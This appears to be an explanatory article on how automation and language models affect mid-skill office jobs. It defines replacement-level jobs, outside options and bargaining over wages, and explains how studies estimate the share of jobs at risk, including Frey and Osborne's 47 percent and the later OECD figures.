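# Replacement-level jobs for college graduates, and what happens to office workers displaced by automation

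## Mid-skill office work and how automation reaches it

For decades, Americans who finished college without a scarce skill could usually find office work. They answered customers' calls, kept accounts, processed insurance claims or compiled figures, often while they looked for something better. Such a position is a replacement-level job, the best job a worker with ordinary credentials can count on getting within a reasonable search. Computers have been taking over parts of this work since the mid-twentieth century, and AI systems that read and write can now do parts that earlier software could not. Economists have tried to estimate how many of these jobs machines could do, and have followed people who lost similar jobs to see where they went.

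Mid-skill knowledge work is office work that handles information by learnable procedures and needs a general education but no scarce expertise. Scarcity matters most for pay. In *AI Could Actually Help Rebuild The Middle Class*, the MIT economist David Autor (2024) argues that expertise earns a premium only if it is both necessary to the result and relatively rare. Air traffic controllers and crossing guards both keep people from colliding, but in 2022 the median controller earned $132,250 and the median guard $33,380. Most controllers could start work as crossing guards immediately, but a guard would need years of training to become a controller. A bookkeeper falls in between, needing months of training that many people could complete.

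### A job as a bundle of tasks

Economists who study automation treat a job as a bundle of tasks and ask whether a person or a machine does each one more cheaply. *Bookkeeping, Accounting, and Auditing Clerks*, from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS), lists the tasks in one office job. These clerks enter transactions, assign costs and receipts to accounts, produce balance sheets, check figures, and reconcile or report any differences. Many also run payroll, send invoices and follow up on overdue bills, which involves talking to clients.

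A new technology can take over one of these tasks, as software did with adding up the columns. It can also help a person do a task, as when a spreadsheet lets the clerk find a discrepancy in minutes. And it can create new tasks. Autor points out that there were no telephone operators until there was a telephone network. In bookkeeping, the Bureau of Labor Statistics expects clerks who no longer type in data to spend more time analysing clients' books and suggesting savings.

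The same software may have all of these effects on one clerk's work, so the change in the number of clerks depends on their balance. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) projects 85,600 fewer bookkeeping jobs by 2035, a 6 percent decline, because fewer employees can do the same amount of work. It also expects the change to come slowly. In *Employment Projections* (2026), the BLS notes that occupations are complex combinations of tasks, and that employers need time to work out how a new technology fits into them. If software does two-fifths of a clerk's work, for example, the employer has to redistribute the remaining tasks among the staff before it can cut the job.

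### Who does this work

Six occupations show the range.

| Occupation | US jobs, 2025 | Median annual pay, May 2025 | Usual education at entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secretaries and administrative assistants | 3,453,100 (2024) | $48,310 | High school diploma |
| Customer service representatives | 2,666,000 | $44,770 | High school diploma |
| Bookkeeping, accounting and auditing clerks | 1,532,400 | $50,670 | Some college, no degree |
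| Human resources specialists | 912,430 | about $75,900 | Bachelor's degree |
| Paralegals and legal assistants | 392,880 | $62,890 | Associate's degree |
| Claims adjusters, appraisers, examiners and investigators | 389,700 | $78,020 | High school diploma; some posts need a bachelor's degree |

Most of these numbers come from Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) occupational profiles, including *Secretaries and Administrative Assistants*, *Customer Service Representatives*, *Paralegals and Legal Assistants* and *Claims Adjusters, Appraisers, Examiners, and Investigators*. The job counts for paralegals and human resources specialists come from the BLS's *Occupational Employment and Wages* (2026), an employer survey that excludes the self-employed. The pay figure for human resources specialists is that survey's median of $36.51 an hour, converted to full-time annual pay. The paralegals' pay comes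 from *National Wages 23-2011.00* on O*NET OnLine, a public database of occupations.

The six together account for about 9.3 million jobs, between 5 and 6 percent of US employment. Pay ranges from a little below the median for all occupations, $50,980, to about 50 percent above it. Secretaries, bookkeepers and customer service staff are at the lower end, and their employers do not usually require a degree.

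Many people in these jobs therefore have no degree, but many others do. The Bureau of Labor Statistics cautions that workers may have more or less education than their occupation typically requires. Some employers prefer bookkeepers with a degree in accounting, and insurers sometimes prefer claims examiners with a bachelor's degree. Graduates are also numerous, with 42.8 percent of Americans aged 25 to 39 holding at least a bachelor's degree in 2024 (Census Bureau, 2025). For someone with a general degree and no specialised training, the degree is mostly an advantage over other applicants for work that many of them could also do.

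### Routine work and the shrinking middle

*The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change* (2003), by David Autor, Frank Levy and Richard Murnane, gives the standard account of what computers do to office jobs. They called a task routine if a machine can do it by following explicit rules that a programmer could write down. Calculating a payroll is routine in this sense, and so is much of record-keeping. A task is non-routine if people can do it but cannot fully state how. Economists call this obstacle to programming Polanyi's paradox, after the philosopher Michael Polanyi, who remarked in 1966 that people know more than they can tell. A child learns to ride a bicycle by practice, without any physics, but before AI a programmer who wanted a robot to ride one had to specify every step and exception.

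Routine work, in the sense used here, can be difficult or well paid. Bookkeeping, for example, is largely routine even though it takes training. Cleaning hotel rooms takes little training but is non-routine, because each room is messy in a different way. Autor, Levy and Murnane predicted that cheaper computing would replace people in routine tasks and make people more productive at solving problems and persuading others. US data from 1960 to 1998 fitted the prediction. Where computers spread, workers did less routine work, both clerical and manual, and more non-routine mental work.

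The most routine jobs were in the middle of the wage scale. Autor traces this to industrial-era offices and factories, which needed many literate, numerate workers to follow instructions exactly and use little discretion. Typists, bookkeepers, inventory clerks and machine operators earned decent pay for this work, but its precision also made it unusually easy to turn into programs. Four middle-wage groups (sales, office and administrative work, production, and machine operation) fell from 60 percent of US employment in 1979 to 46 percent in 2012, according to Autor's *Why Are There Still So Many Jobs?* (2015).

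Autor blames globalisation as well as computers, and globalisation hit factory work especially hard. Workers who would once have qualified for clerical or production jobs went into food service, cleaning, security and personal care. Software could not do that work, but the extra applicants held down wages that were already low. Professionals did well because easier access to information left them more time for the decisions their clients paid for. The wage advantage of college graduates over other workers rose from 1980 until 2015 and has been flat since, according to Katz's *Beyond the Race between Education and Technology* (2025).

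Employers still hire many office workers even as office work's share of employment falls. The Bureau of Labor Statistics projects that employment in office and administrative support occupations will decline over the decade to 2035, but that these occupations will still have about 1.7 million openings a year, because employers replace people who retire or move to other work. This turnover is one reason clerical work could remain a fallback while it shrank.

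### What language models add

Large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn from huge amounts of text instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. This lets them avoid Polanyi's paradox, at least for work done in words, because a system that can learn to summarise letters from examples doesn't need anyone to state the rules. Katz similarly distinguishes classical computing, which largely automates routine tasks, from AI, which can learn and so may automate non-routine ones.

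Insurance claims show why this matters in an office. Older software could calculate a payment once someone had entered the facts in the right fields. A person had to do that because the facts arrived in police reports, witnesses' statements and doctors' letters, no two of them alike. An adjuster read them, judged what was relevant and wrote a report for the examiner. A language model can do much of that reading and drafting. It cannot walk through a flooded house, and negotiating with an upset policyholder is a different kind of task, so part of the adjuster's job remains. But much of the work that computers had left to office workers was reading, writing and simple analysis, and that work is no longer protected by computers' inability to do it.

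Autor drew a hopeful conclusion from this in 2024. Earlier computers made following procedures less valuable and judgement more valuable, which favoured doctors, lawyers and other elite experts. AI could supply some of that judgement and so let people with less training take on higher-stakes decisions. Autor presents this as achievable, not as a forecast. But by Autor's own account of expertise, if a tool lets many more people do a task well, the skill becomes less scarce and the pay premium for it should fall. A claims clerk with an AI assistant might become a better-paid examiner, or one of many people who could now do an examiner's job. The outcome depends on how much judgement the tool leaves to the person and how many people have the training to exercise it.

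Autor also thought at the time that AI was the reverse of older software, good at improvising but untrustworthy with facts and numbers. That contrast has weakened because AI agents, which carry out tasks over many steps, can run spreadsheets and other ordinary programs. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026) that, about half the time, public models could complete tasks that take a skilled person up to 27 hours, up from about one hour in March 2025. These were largely software tasks with checkable answers, so the figure applies only loosely to work in a claims department.

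There is no sign yet of mass unemployment. The US unemployment rate was 4.0 percent in November 2026, down from 4.5 percent a year earlier, and 2.4 percent for people aged 25 and over with a bachelor's degree or more, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026). But these rates are a poor gauge of office work. A graduate who waits tables counts as employed, and the 2.4 percent leaves out everyone under 25, including most new graduates. The overall rate fell because the labour force shrank by about a million, while employment also fell slightly. Financial firms had cut 129,000 jobs since May 2025, though the Bureau does not attribute the cuts to AI. These cuts matter for office work because banks, insurers and related businesses employed nearly two in five of the clerks covered by the Bureau's *Financial Clerks*.

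### Exposed, automated, lost, displaced

People often confuse four things when they debate AI and jobs. An exposed task is one that a technology could do or speed up. An automated task is one that an employer has handed over to a machine. A lost job is a position that an employer has eliminated. A displaced worker is someone who loses a job because the employer closed, moved, cut the position or had too little work, not because of anything the worker did.

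Suppose an insurer employs ten clerks to copy details from claim forms into a database. When a model that can read the forms goes on sale, the task becomes exposed to automation at every insurer in the country, but no clerk's work has changed yet. The task is automated at the insurers that buy the model, connect it to their records and check its errors. If the ten clerks move to disputed claims, no job is lost. The insurer may instead decide that eight clerks are enough. If two clerks retire that year and are not replaced, two jobs are lost but no one is displaced. If nobody retires, two clerks are displaced.

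The widely quoted estimate that 47 percent of US jobs are at risk from computers concerns what machines could do, which is the first step in this sequence. Exposure alone does not determine whether employment rises or falls. TechInformed, a technology news site, reports that the BLS lists both customer service representatives and web developers as very highly exposed to AI, yet projects that employment will fall 5 percent for the representatives and grow nearly 4 percent for the developers by 2035.

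An occupation can shrink without displacing many people. The projected loss of 85,600 bookkeeping jobs averages under 9,000 a year, while the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) expects about 144,100 openings a year as people leave. Employers could in principle manage the whole decline without dismissing anyone, though a firm that installs new software over one summer may not wait for retirements. The decline may also be larger than projected. The BLS assumes that technology will advance at its historical pace, and warns that its methods are unlikely to give reasonable results if progress is much faster. It projected a 4 percent decline in office and administrative support jobs for 2023 to 2033, and projects the same percentage decline, or 752,100 jobs, for 2025 to 2035.

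Many displaced workers earn less for years, even after they find new jobs. Comparable work means a new job that requires similar skills and credentials to the old one and pays about the same after inflation. At the median wages above, a claims examiner who becomes a human resources specialist comes close to this, if the skills carry over. One who becomes a customer service representative takes a pay cut of more than 40 percent, but the official figures count both workers as employed.

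An insurer that lets two clerks retire without replacing them avoids layoffs, but leaves two fewer jobs for new applicants. A graduate who might have been hired for one of them is not counted as a displaced worker, because they never held the job.

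## What a replacement-level job is

If the insurer never hires the graduate, how much that person loses depends on what they do instead. The term "replacement-level" for this kind of fallback comes from baseball, where statisticians had to decide what to compare a player with.

### The baseball statistic

In baseball, a replacement-level player is one of ordinary skill whom any team can add at minimal cost. The statistics writer Bill James adopted the term in 1983 and argued that replacement level was a better baseline than the average. Teams keep players who slip a little below average, James pointed out, but release those who drop below replacement level. Comparison with the average also understates what a team loses when a decent player leaves, because the available substitute is usually worse than average.

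Statisticians later turned the idea into a number called wins above replacement, which estimates how many extra games a team wins by fielding a given player instead of a replacement. The statistics site FanGraphs puts a replacement-level player 17.5 runs below an average one over 600 plate appearances, about a full season of batting. Ten runs are worth roughly one win, so an average player adds about 1.75 wins over a replacement. A team of replacement-level players would win about 52 of its 162 games.

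The baseline depends on the position. JLC's *Defining a key employee*, an article for building contractors, compares two hitters from the 2003 season, Javy Lopez and Richie Sexson, whose raw production was roughly the same. Lopez was a catcher, and catchers who hit well are hard to find, so he contributed 78.0 more runs than a replacement at his position. Sexson, a first baseman, contributed 58.7 more than a replacement at his.

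### The employer's question and the worker's

The article advises contractors that a key employee is one who is hard to replace, and may not be the one with the most authority. An employer who thinks this way is comparing each person with a replacement-level worker, someone the firm could hire quickly at the going wage. In *Applying “VORP” to the Entertainment Industry*, the Entertainment Strategy Guy asks managers to make the same comparison for the people sitting around them, but admits that businesses rarely use the measure.

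80,000 Hours, which gives advice on careers that do good, applied similar reasoning to jobseekers. If someone else would have done the job anyway, the person who takes it adds only the difference between what the two would achieve. 80,000 Hours later played this down in *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015). Sometimes nobody else would have filled the job. When someone would have, the person who got the offer was the top candidate and may be much better than the runner-up. The runner-up is also free to work elsewhere, with effects that are hard to trace.

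These writers all ask what a worker is worth to an employer or to the world. A worker who might be laid off needs to know how easily they could replace the job, just as the team manager needed to know how easily they could replace a player. The replacement-level job is the best one the worker can count on getting within a reasonable search. That excludes a lucky offer through a friend and an excellent post that takes two years to find. The Economic Policy Institute (EPI), a US think tank, studied what keeps workers from changing jobs and found similar limits. Workers may find no other job, take too long to find one, or find only bad ones, and some cannot afford the move.

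*The messy middle*, by the policy researcher Molly Kinder, describes two people who had reached their fallback. One was a senior official at USAID, the US foreign aid agency, who was nearly fifty when the government dismantled it. She was considering a 60 percent pay cut to start again as a teacher. The other was a semiconductor engineer in his sixties who was driving for Uber and saw Waymo's driverless taxis as a threat to that job too. AI had not directly displaced either of them, but the engineer's case shows that automation can threaten a worker's fallback separately from the job the worker trained for.

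### Outside options and reservation wages

"Replacement-level job" is a borrowed phrase with no standard definition in economics. The nearest economic concept is the outside option, the value of what a worker would do if their present job ended. The worker might take another job, live on unemployment benefits or go back to study. A related idea is the reservation wage, the lowest pay at which a person would accept a job.

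A graduate's reservation wage, the lowest pay they would accept, can be far from what their replacement-level job pays. Suppose two graduates could each count on a $58,000 job after six months of looking. One lives rent-free with parents and turns down anything under $65,000. The other has rent due and would take $40,000 next week. The replacement-level job is the same for both, but their savings and family circumstances give them very different reservation wages.

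A worker's next best job may be in another town or need different skills, as Caldwell and Danieli (2022) note in their research slides, *Outside Options in the Labor Market*. It may also be much worse for one worker than for another who is just as productive. In the simplest model of a labour market, with perfect competition, an equally attractive job is always available elsewhere, so every worker earns exactly what their work adds to the firm's output, and losing a job leaves no one worse off.

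Nobody can directly observe the jobs a person could have had, so *Outside Options in the Labour Market* (Caldwell and Danieli, 2024) estimates them from where similar people work. Workers probably have more options if people with the same skills and home area are spread over many kinds of job than if nearly all of them do one kind. The paper's "outside options index" takes account of skills, preferences and commuting costs, and the paper uses it to calculate how much options affect the earnings of equally productive workers. In German data, differences in options explained 20 percent of the earnings gap between men and women, and most of the difference in options came from commuting. For example, a bookkeeper who has to collect a child at three o'clock can't work as far from home, so she has fewer employers to choose from than an equally good bookkeeper who doesn't.

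### A worked example

In a hypothetical example, an analyst earns $72,000 a year. If the job ended, the analyst could get one paying $58,000 after a six-month search.

In the first year the analyst would earn nothing for six months and then $29,000, half of the $58,000 salary. The loss that year is $72,000 minus $29,000, or $43,000. In each later year the loss is $14,000, the difference between the two salaries.

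Now suppose automation doesn't affect the analyst's own job but removes many of the $58,000 jobs, so the best one the analyst can count on pays $48,000, about the median for secretaries and administrative assistants in the United States. The loss rises to $48,000 in the first year and $24,000 in each later year. Over ten years, with no raises in any of the jobs, the total cost of being laid off rises from $169,000 to $264,000.

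A longer search adds to the loss mainly in the first year. If the fallback still paid $58,000 but took nine months to find instead of six, the first year's loss would be $57,500, and losses in later years would stay the same. These figures leave out taxes, unemployment benefits and health insurance. Benefits would reduce the loss, while a period without employer-paid insurance could increase it substantially.

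### The effect on people who keep their jobs

The analyst in the example can lose money without being laid off. Economists often model pay as a bargain, in which worker and employer share whatever they gain by staying together. The usual formula is

w = r + φ(p − r)

where w is the worker's pay, r is the value of the outside option, p is the value of what the worker produces, and φ (phi) is the worker's bargaining power, a number between 0 and 1.

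The formula comes from the mathematician John Nash's work on bargaining. The worker gains w − r from the job and the employer gains p − w. Nash's solution is the wage that maximizes (w − r)^φ × (p − w)^(1 − φ). At that wage, φ(p − w) = (1 − φ)(w − r), and solving for w gives the formula above.

Say the analyst produces $86,000 a year and φ is 0.5, so that the two sides split the gain equally. With a fallback of $58,000, the gain is $28,000 and the analyst gets half of it on top of the fallback, which makes $72,000. When the fallback drops to $48,000, the gain is $38,000, and pay comes to $48,000 plus $19,000, or $67,000. The analyst does the same work for $5,000 less. (Strictly, r should also allow for the six months without pay. Using the salary alone keeps the sum simple.)

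In general, pay falls by 1 − φ dollars for every dollar that r falls. Workers with little bargaining power therefore lose the most when their fallback gets worse. At a φ of 0.2, the same $10,000 fall in the fallback would lower their pay by $8,000. Few employers would cut a salary outright, so the loss would more likely come as smaller raises and lower offers to new staff.

Automation could also raise pay by making the analyst more productive. If new software raised p from $86,000 to $96,000 while the fallback fell to $48,000, the formula would put pay back at $72,000. Whether people who keep their jobs end up earning more depends on which change is larger.

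A poor outside option can hold down pay even without bargaining. In CORE Econ's *The labor discipline model*, a textbook account, the employer sets a wage and a required level of effort, and the worker decides whether to work or shirk. If the employer catches her shirking, he fires her and she receives her outside option. The worse that option is, the stronger the threat of dismissal, so a lower wage is enough to keep her working.

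There is evidence that pay responds to outside options, but it is hard to obtain. Anything that improves a worker's prospects elsewhere, such as a new skill, may also make the worker more productive in the present job, so a raise could be due to either. In *Outside Options, Bargaining, and Wages*, Caldwell and Harmon got around this with monthly Danish records that link workers' pay to job opportunities at their former coworkers' firms. People often hear about jobs from former coworkers, so a change in hiring at those firms alters what a worker knows about other jobs without altering how well they do their own.

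Many workers, however, are wrong about their options. In *Worker Beliefs about Outside Options*, Jäger, Roth and colleagues asked German employees what they would earn if they had to leave their jobs, and compared the answers with objective benchmarks, mainly the pay changes of coworkers who did have to leave. Employees whose pay would change by 10 percent expected a change of only 1 percent, because they assumed that other firms paid about what they already earned. Those in low-paying firms underestimated what they could earn elsewhere. The formula works as written only when both sides know r. An analyst who makes the same mistake as these employees might not notice that the fallback had dropped from $58,000 to $48,000, and would keep asking for the same raise.

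### What graduates have fallen back on

The best continuous record of American graduates' fallback jobs comes from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York (the New York Fed). It counts graduates as underemployed if their job typically does not require a degree, based on a government survey of what each occupation requires. In the third quarter of 2026, 42.5 percent of recent graduates were underemployed, according to the news report *College graduate unemployment eases* (2026). The rate was 41.5 percent at the start of the year. Over the same months, recent graduates' unemployment rate fell from about 5.7 to 5.2 percent, which is consistent with some of them settling for non-degree jobs, but both changes are small.

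The underemployment rate for graduates of all ages was 34 percent in June 2026, Wildavsky (2026) reports in *The Misplaced Panic Over “Underemployed” College Graduates*. According to Dror Poleg, who charts the same data, "recent" graduates are those aged 22 to 27 and "all" graduates are those aged 22 to 65.

For decades, a large minority of graduates have worked in jobs that did not need their degree. A New York Fed economist told Poets&Quants for Undergrads that roughly a third of all graduates are underemployed at every point in the business cycle (*More Than Half Of Recent 4-Year College Grads Are Underemployed*). The rate for recent graduates has been higher, at about 43 percent, except during the technology boom of the late 1990s. Putterman (2026), in the fact-check *Is underemployment for young US college grads 70%*, gives a range of 38 to 48 percent since 2008.

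A higher, widely quoted figure comes from the Strada Education Foundation and the Burning Glass Institute, which study education and work. They reported in 2024 that 52 percent of new graduates were underemployed and that 45 percent still were a decade later. Wildavsky objects that they counted only people who stopped at a bachelor's degree. That leaves out the 38 percent of graduates who went on to further degrees, including doctors and lawyers. The New York Fed includes them, so its figures are the better guide to graduates as a whole. But the Strada figure may be more accurate for graduates with a general degree and no plans for further study.

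Neither figure measures how good the fallback job is. An underemployed graduate may be a barista or a well-paid insurance adjuster. The New York Fed used to sort these jobs into "good non-college jobs" and "low-wage jobs", but stopped updating the split after the second quarter of 2023. The good non-college jobs were the closest to replacement-level jobs for graduates.

*Some college graduates are taking lower paying jobs*, from the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a think tank, cites Burning Glass Institute research finding that underemployed graduates earn about a third less than graduates in jobs that typically need a degree. That puts their pay closer to that of people who finished only high school. Some of the gap probably comes from differences between the two groups of graduates, and would exist whatever jobs they held. AEI also reports that the share of secretaries and administrative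 assistants with a bachelor's degree rose from 9 percent in 1990 to 35 percent in 2023. Part of the rise is because more Americans now have degrees. At the 2023 share, more than a million American graduates work in these jobs.

The underemployment rate is also a poor indicator of whether fallback jobs are disappearing, because it covers only people who have work. Suppose 42 of 100 employed recent graduates are in jobs that don't need a degree. If ten of the 42 lose those jobs and find nothing else, the rate falls from 42 percent to about 36 percent (32 of 90), which would look like an improvement. Detecting a loss of replacement-level jobs therefore requires looking at the unemployment rate as well.

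### Why a fallback job pays what it does

Autor (2024) argues in *Applying AI to Rebuild Middle Class Jobs* that expertise, the knowledge or competency needed to do a particular task, earns a premium only if it is both necessary and scarce. This explains why these jobs pay modestly even when the work matters. A firm needs accurate invoices, for example, but the skill of producing them is not scarce.

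The bargaining formula above has no place for scarcity, because it assumes that an employer who loses the analyst gets nothing. Usually the employer can hire someone else. Let k be what the employer would clear in a year, after paying wages, from the best available replacement. The gain from keeping the analyst is then smaller, and the formula becomes

w = r + φ(p − k − r)

If the skill is rare and k is zero, the analyst with a $58,000 fallback earns $72,000 as before. If the employer could hire someone who would leave it $6,000 ahead, k is $6,000 and the analyst earns $69,000. If the replacement is just as productive and willing to work for $58,000, k is $28,000, which leaves nothing to share, and the analyst earns $58,000. A worker who is replacement-level to the employer therefore earns no more than the replacement-level job pays. Software that does the analyst's work also raises k, so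 it lowers the analyst's pay just as a cheap replacement would.

Technology can remove either of Autor's conditions. Typesetting and spell-checking once earned a premium, until machines made the human skill unnecessary. A tool that lets novices do skilled work removes the scarcity. Autor thinks AI could, if people use it well, help workers with a foundation of training and experience do higher-value work. He compares such a tool to a nail gun, which saves a roofer time but is dangerous for a home hobbyist.

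It isn't clear which of the two a general graduate resembles. Autor says the elite experts who make decisions typically have college or graduate degrees, and that the losses from computerisation fell mainly on the 60 percent of adults without a degree. But about a third of graduates work in jobs that don't require a degree, so many graduates are not experts in Autor's sense. Someone with a history degree and two years in claims has some of the foundation, but whether it is enough probably depends more on the experience than on the degree.

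### No single floor

The main objection to the idea of a replacement-level job is that no single job fits the description. Baseball has the same problem on a smaller scale, since the sites that publish wins above replacement calculate it differently and critics call the replacement level arbitrary. For a graduate, an economist might choose the lower quartile of graduates' pay (the level that three-quarters of them exceed), the median pay of secretaries, or the pay that last year's laid-off analysts got in their next jobs. The size of the loss depends on that choice. It is easier to tell whether the loss is growing or shrinking, as long as the measure stays the same from year to year.

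The floor also varies with the job a person is leaving. Schubert, Stansbury and Taska (2021), in *Employer Concentration and Outside Options*, used the résumés of 16 million American workers to track job moves. Workers often changed occupation, but far more often in some occupations than in others. The realistic fallback is therefore a different kind of work for some people and the same job at another firm for others. Researchers can estimate a worker's fallback from data like these by averaging local pay in all other occupations, giving most weight to those that have many jobs nearby and that people in the worker's occupation often move into. The estimate will differ for two claims clerks with identical records if one lives in Hartford, a centre of the insurance industry, and the other in a small town with one insurer.

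Field of study also matters. Initial earnings of graduates in the majors most exposed to AI have fallen 13 percent since 2022, partly because more of them have gone into lower-paying sectors, according to *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper. Young graduates are more often underemployed than older ones, but they have less pay to lose. Kinder's aid official faced a 60 percent pay cut because her salary reflected experience that no other employer needed.

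The replacement level also depends on the business cycle. Unemployment among recent graduates rose from 3.6 percent in March 2019 to 5.6 percent in March 2026. EPI's *Class of 2026* (2026) suggests that the biggest cause may be weak hiring across the economy rather than AI. Only about one in ten young college graduates works in the technology industry, and employment there has fallen just 0.7 percent since 2023. If EPI is right, the replacement level should partly recover when hiring does, as it has after past recessions, whereas a decline caused by software taking over the work would not reverse in this way.

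A replacement-level job is also a dependable fallback only when few people need one at the same time. A baseball team can sign a replacement catcher cheaply because the other teams are not all looking for one that week. A single laid-off analyst can probably get the $58,000 job, but if every employer in the city cuts its analysts in the same year, several hundred people will apply for the same few openings, and most of them will have to look for lower-paid work.

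## How the share of jobs at risk is calculated

Whether many office workers will need the same fallback jobs at once depends partly on how much of their work machines can do. *The Future of Employment* (2013), by Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of the University of Oxford, estimated that 47 percent of US jobs were at risk, meaning that computers and robots could take over the whole occupation, "perhaps" within a decade or two. Later researchers used the same expert judgements of what machines can do but arrived at 9 and 14 percent, mostly because they counted differently.

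### Scoring whole occupations

Frey and Osborne began with the 2010 edition of O\*NET, which lists what workers in each occupation do and the abilities they need. They matched its entries to official employment figures, which gave them 702 occupations covering 138 million US jobs.

Frey and Osborne thought machine learning, in which software finds patterns in data, let computers replace people in more than routine tasks. Economists had mostly assumed that routine tasks were the limit. With enough data, Frey and Osborne argued, computers could do almost any task that did not run into one of three bottlenecks. Robots were still clumsy with irregular objects in cluttered places, programmers could not define what makes a new idea valuable clearly enough to program it, and software was bad at recognising and responding to people's emotions.

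Next they labeled 70 of the occupations by hand. With a group of machine-learning researchers, they read O\*NET's description of each one and gave it a 1 if they judged that the best equipment then available could do all of its tasks, given plenty of data, and a 0 if not. They chose only occupations they felt sure about, and ended up with 37 ones and 33 zeros. Cashiers, taxi drivers and data entry keyers got a 1, as did many office workers, including claims adjusters, paralegals, accountants, loan officers and insurance underwriters. Physicians, clergy and plumbers got a 0.

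A statistical model then extended these judgements to the other 632 occupations, using nine O\*NET measures that correspond to the bottlenecks. Three describe physical work: finger dexterity, manual dexterity, and how often the job requires working in cramped spaces. Originality and knowledge of the fine arts represent creativity, while social perceptiveness, negotiation, persuasion, and caring for others represent social skill. Most of the measures are levels illustrated with examples. A low level of manual dexterity is enough to screw in a light bulb, and a high level is needed for open-heart surgery.

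The model, called a Gaussian process classifier, assumes that occupations with similar measures are about equally easy to automate. It gives each occupation a number f, which can be positive or negative, and converts it into a probability:

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−f))

An f of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, an f of 0.85 gives 0.70, and an f of 3.9 gives 0.98. An occupation that resembles none of the 70 gets a probability close to 0.5, because the model has no data on similar occupations.

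To check the model, Frey and Osborne trained it on half of the 70 occupations, had it predict the labels of the other half, and repeated this for 100 random splits. Given one occupation they had labelled automatable and one they had not, the model ranked the first higher about 89 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. This shows that the labels were consistently related to the nine measures, but not that they were right, since nobody had yet automated these occupations.

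The model also rescored the 70 occupations it was trained on, and some of its scores contradicted the researchers' labels. Waiters, labelled 0, scored 0.94, and surveyors, labelled 1, scored 0.38. Frey and Osborne expected some of these differences because they treated their labels as uncertain measurements that the model could correct.

Bookkeeping clerks were not among the 70, so their score of 0.98 comes entirely from the nine measures. None of the nine covers reading, writing or calculation. An office job that requires little originality, persuasion or care for others therefore scores high, even if it is demanding in other ways. Claims adjusters also scored 0.98, general secretaries 0.96 and paralegals 0.94. Customer service representatives scored only 0.55, and the category closest to human resources specialists scored 0.31.

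Finally, Frey and Osborne sorted the occupations into three bands by estimated probability of automation. Those above 0.7 were high risk and accounted for 47 percent of US employment. Another 19 percent of employment fell between 0.3 and 0.7, and 33 percent fell below 0.3.

### Scoring individual workers

In the main reply, *The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries* (2016), the economists Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn objected that machines usually take over tasks, not whole occupations, and that people with the same job title often do different tasks. They used a survey by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, in which workers reported what they did at work.

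Arntz and colleagues first matched each American in the survey to the Frey and Osborne scores for that person's occupation. The survey recorded occupations only in broad groups, so one worker could have several possible scores. They therefore estimated an equation that predicted the score from the worker's tasks, education, pay, industry and firm size. They gave more weight to the possible score closest to the prediction, estimated the equation again, and repeated this until the weights stopped changing. Then they used the final equation to score workers in the United States and 20 other countries.

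Jobs that involved cooperating with colleagues or influencing people got lower scores, and jobs with a lot of selling, exchanging information or manual work got higher ones. Nine percent of American workers scored 70 percent or more. The average for all 21 countries was also 9 percent, and the share ranged from 6 percent in South Korea and Estonia to 12 percent in Germany and Austria. An earlier study that applied Frey and Osborne's occupational scores directly to Germany had put 59 percent of jobs there at risk.

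Scoring a whole occupation and scoring each worker in it can produce different shares of jobs at risk. In a group of 100 bookkeepers, 30 might spend the day typing in invoices, while the other 70 also meet clients, chase late payments and explain discrepancies to managers. Frey and Osborne give the occupation a single score of 0.98, so all 100 jobs count as at risk. A method that scores each worker might give the 30 data-entry clerks 85 percent and the others 55 percent. With a 70 percent cut-off, only the 30 clerks' jobs would count as at risk.

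The real proportion may not be far from this. In a separate American survey, Arntz and colleagues found that only 24 percent of bookkeeping clerks did their jobs without group work or face-to-face contact. Among retail salespeople, whose risk of automation Frey and Osborne scored at 0.92, it was 4 percent. But these figures don't measure how much of the job the contact takes up, so the other 76 percent of bookkeeping clerks includes both those who meet a client twice a month and those who meet clients all day.

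The lower total is also partly a product of the statistics. Predictions from an equation like this one tend to vary less than the scores they are meant to predict, because the equation captures only some of the reasons the scores differ. Very high scores come down and very low scores go up. Arntz and colleagues found this pattern, with fewer jobs at both extremes and more in the middle. Some of it reflects real differences between workers in the same occupation, and some would have appeared even without those differences. The equation also included pay and education, so two people with identical tasks could get different scores.

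In *Automation, skills use and training* (OECD, 2018), Nedelkoska and Quintini used the same survey but tried to stay closer to the original method. Quintini describes their approach in a 2019 set of slides with the same title. The Canadian part of the survey has much finer occupational codes, so they could find the occupations that Frey and Osborne had assessed. They related that assessment to workers' answers about tasks similar to the original bottlenecks, and used the result to score jobs in other countries.

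Across 32 countries, 14 percent of jobs scored 70 percent or more for risk of automation. Another 32 percent scored between 50 and 70 percent, according to a press summary on the website beSpacific. Nedelkoska and Quintini expected jobs in this second group to change a great deal but not necessarily disappear. The share of jobs at high risk ranged from 6.5 percent in Norway to 34.6 percent in Slovakia. About 70 percent of the variation between countries came from differences in the work people do within the same industry, and the rest came from differences in the mix of industries.

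Finer codes and closer attention to the bottlenecks probably explain some of the difference between 9 and 14 percent. But neither figure is an independent check on Frey and Osborne, because any mistake they made about what computers could do would also affect both later estimates.

### Moving the cut-off

All of these totals depend on the cut-off the researcher chooses, and nothing in the methods requires it to be 70 percent. The table applies three cut-offs to the 100 imaginary bookkeepers and to Frey and Osborne's list.

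| Cut-off | Bookkeepers at risk, one score for the occupation | Bookkeepers at risk, one score per worker | Occupations at or above the cut-off in Frey and Osborne |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 percent | 100 | 100 | 404 of 702 |
| 70 percent | 100 | 30 | 320 of 702 |
| 90 percent | 100 | 0 | 171 of 702 |

Scoring individual workers puts more jobs in the middle of the risk range, where a small change in the threshold for high risk matters most. With a threshold of 50 percent, Nedelkoska and Quintini would have reported 46 percent of jobs at high risk, almost exactly Frey and Osborne's figure. Frey and Osborne would have reported 66 percent if they had set their threshold at 30 percent.

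The share for office work is just as sensitive to the cutoff. Of the six office occupations described earlier, secretaries, bookkeepers, paralegals and claims adjusters score above 0.7. They hold 5.8 million of the 9.3 million jobs, or 62 percent. Lowering the cutoff to 0.5 adds customer service representatives and raises the share to 90 percent.

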